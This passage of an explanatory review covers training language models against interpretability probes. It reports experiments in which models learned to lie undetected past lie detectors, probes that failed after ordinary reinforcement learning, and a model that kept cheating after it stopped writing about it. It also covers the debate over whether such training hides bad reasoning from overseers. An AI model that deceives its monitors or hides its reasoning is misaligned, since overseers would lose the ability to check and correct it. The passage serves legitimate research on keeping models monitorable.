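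The training algorithm greatly affected how often models lied. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training favors those with the highest scores, so the model can discover which kinds of replies score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies. With DPO and realistic detectors, models lied less than 25% of the time, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

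Under GRPO, the amount of lying also depended on the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original, mostly honest model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of replies were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of them, the penalty's strength made much less difference.

The two detectors in that comparison were the same probe with different thresholds, one of which wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful replies and the other 1%. A developer who chose the 0.1% threshold in order to need fewer expert labels would have been much more likely to get a dishonest model. The best threshold for training may therefore differ from the best one for monitoring, where false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

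More false alarms are acceptable here because an expert reviews each flagged reply, and a truthful one keeps its point. Cundy and Gleave also tried penalizing every flagged reply without a review, which removes the need for most expert labels. In preliminary results, lying became more common again when they set the detector to catch nearly every lie, possibly because the model learned more about the detector from the many false alarms.

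### Readouts can fail without being a target

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also found that the training method matters. They trained Gemma-3-1B to reply to toxic online comments without being toxic itself. In one experiment, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe chose the most and least toxic as a pair for DPO. For comparison, they had an ordinary text classifier choose the pairs. They then measured how well other probes could detect toxicity in the trained models:

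| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes held back from training | AUROC, probes fitted afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. All three methods reduced this, and their results differed by a few replies out of 100. Toxicity was harder to read after training with the text classifier than after training with probes, the opposite of what critics of probe-based training would expect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that pairs chosen by a probe encourage a model to preserve the distinction the probe reads, but they didn't test this explanation. They ran each version once and call the results noisy. They also could not tell whether DPO with probes had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic replies.

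In the other experiment, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a fixed probe penalized it for toxic activations. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it, so the penalty may have had almost no effect. New probes still detected toxicity well after the training.

Other evidence suggests that a readout can fail even when nobody trains against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which four models received ordinary reinforcement learning that took no account of the probes. Afterward, the probes' average AUROC on subjects outside the training domain was 0.376, which is worse than guessing. The probes tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

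In the paper's experiments, probes fitted only to cases where the model cooperated scored near zero when it deceived, while probes fitted to a mixture of both reached 1.000. The information was still in the network, but the first probes had learned something that correlated with truth only when the model cooperated. Keeping a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work.

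### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Interpretability tools, such as probes, read what goes on inside a network. In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on them "the most forbidden technique". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* attributes to him the view that nobody should ever do it. The usual worry is that a model penalized for bad thoughts learns to hide them. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* warns that training pressure eventually degrades any such tool.

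OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning fits this pattern, since the model kept cheating after it stopped writing about cheating. Critics also argue that a model's internals deserve special protection because they are the last thing left to check. A developer who trains on a model's behavior can still check its reasoning, and one who trains on its reasoning can still check its activations. If developers also train on activations and the bad behavior disappears, they may have no independent way to tell whether the model has improved.

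Some critics also worry about commercial incentives. If penalizing an internal signal seems to solve a problem, they expect companies to adopt the method unless someone proves that it hides the problem. They think companies should have to show that the method is safe before they use it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in February 2026 that researchers should study these methods instead of treating them as taboo. Developers want some things that are hard to specify through behavior, such as a model doing the right thing for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching. A reward based on internals might distinguish the two. Nanda also points out that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Experiments are needed to determine whether internals are a worse target than behavior.

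Nanda doubts that the tools are as valuable for audits as the critics assume, and does not yet trust any existing lie detector. Training may also break only some of the tools. If linear probes fail, activation oracles might still work, and a probe for a different concept might still be reliable. Nanda isn't recommending the method for the most advanced models, and wants to know how much damage it does before anyone decides whether to use it.

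Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues work, makes a more ambitious case for using interpretability in training. Its *Intentional design* compares training to a very expensive lottery ticket, because developers choose the data and the objective but find out what the model learned only afterward. Interpretability could let them see and guide what the model learns during training. Critics on LessWrong, a discussion forum, worried that Goodfire would sell such methods to leading AI companies, although Nanda did not believe this was its main plan.

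Nanda shares some of the critics' worry about refitting probes, and expects it to make the training more effective but also more dangerous. Refitting the probe as the model trains puts pressure on the model to become hard for any probe to read, whereas training against a fixed probe may break only that probe, and an overseer can fit another.

The September 2026 experiments support the first half of this prediction but show little sign of the second, since new probes worked nearly as well as before. But when the researchers refitted the probes from scratch at every step, harmfulness became harder to read in some of the later layers. Fifty steps may be too few to show whether this would get worse.

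*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers train on interpretability once, at the end, and do no capabilities training afterward. It argues that the danger comes from repetition, because training for new abilities creates new bad behaviors, training on interpretability removes only the ones that interpretability tools can detect, and after many rounds only the undetectable ones are left. The Llama model that lost its harmlessness after 400 ordinary conversations is another reason to put interpretability training last. However, even a single round can favor bad behaviors that the tools miss, as the models that learned to lie past a detector show.

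### Choosing what to read and what to hold back

A developer who wants to use a readout in training first has to choose which model's activations to read. Only the trained model's own activations could reveal what it now believes, but training changes them. In both experiments that applied a fixed probe to them, the probe achieved little. If the reward depends on the model's own activations, the evidence favors refitting the probe throughout training.

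A fixed probe makes more sense on a frozen copy of the model, because the copy's encoding doesn't change. This worked for hallucinations and, with a sensitive enough detector, for lies. It is better suited to questions the copy can judge from the text, such as whether a correction is sound, than to questions about what the trained model has newly learned. The experiments with lie detectors also support training on fixed pairs of replies rather than letting the model search for replies that score well. If the model does search, they support a strong penalty for drift.

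The researchers kept refitting the probe on the same labelled examples, which works as long as those examples resemble the dishonesty they want to prevent. If the model develops a new kind of dishonesty, someone has to recognize and label it before a refitted probe can learn to detect it. People can do this for toxic comments, but not for beliefs they cannot check, such as a belief about whether the diamond is still in the vault.

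The developer also has to decide which readers to keep out of training and use only for audits. Cundy and Gleave recommend separate monitoring to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used in training. A second probe fitted to the same examples is a weak choice because it may make the same mistakes as the first. An activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder would be more independent, but none of the four studies tested whether these tools still work after a model has been trained against probes.

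Keeping a reader out of training also means not using it to choose between models. Suppose a dishonest model has a 5% chance of passing an audit by luck. If a developer trains 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Releasing whichever model passes would make the audit part of training, even though the reader's score was never used as a reward. The developer can use one reader to compare versions and save another for the final choice.

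A readout held back from training also needs to be tested on the finished model, in cases where the model is known to be honest and cases where it is known to deceive. Probes that worked on cooperative models ranked answers the wrong way round on deceptive ones, so a good result before training doesn't show that the readout will work afterwards.

All of this evidence comes from short training runs on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Two of the three honesty scores on MASK came from models trained for only 17 and 18 steps of 16 prompts each. Larger models may be easier to read, since the lie detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. But Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies a detector misses, and they note that developers of reasoning models are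 using weaker and weaker penalties for drift. Their own comparison of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.
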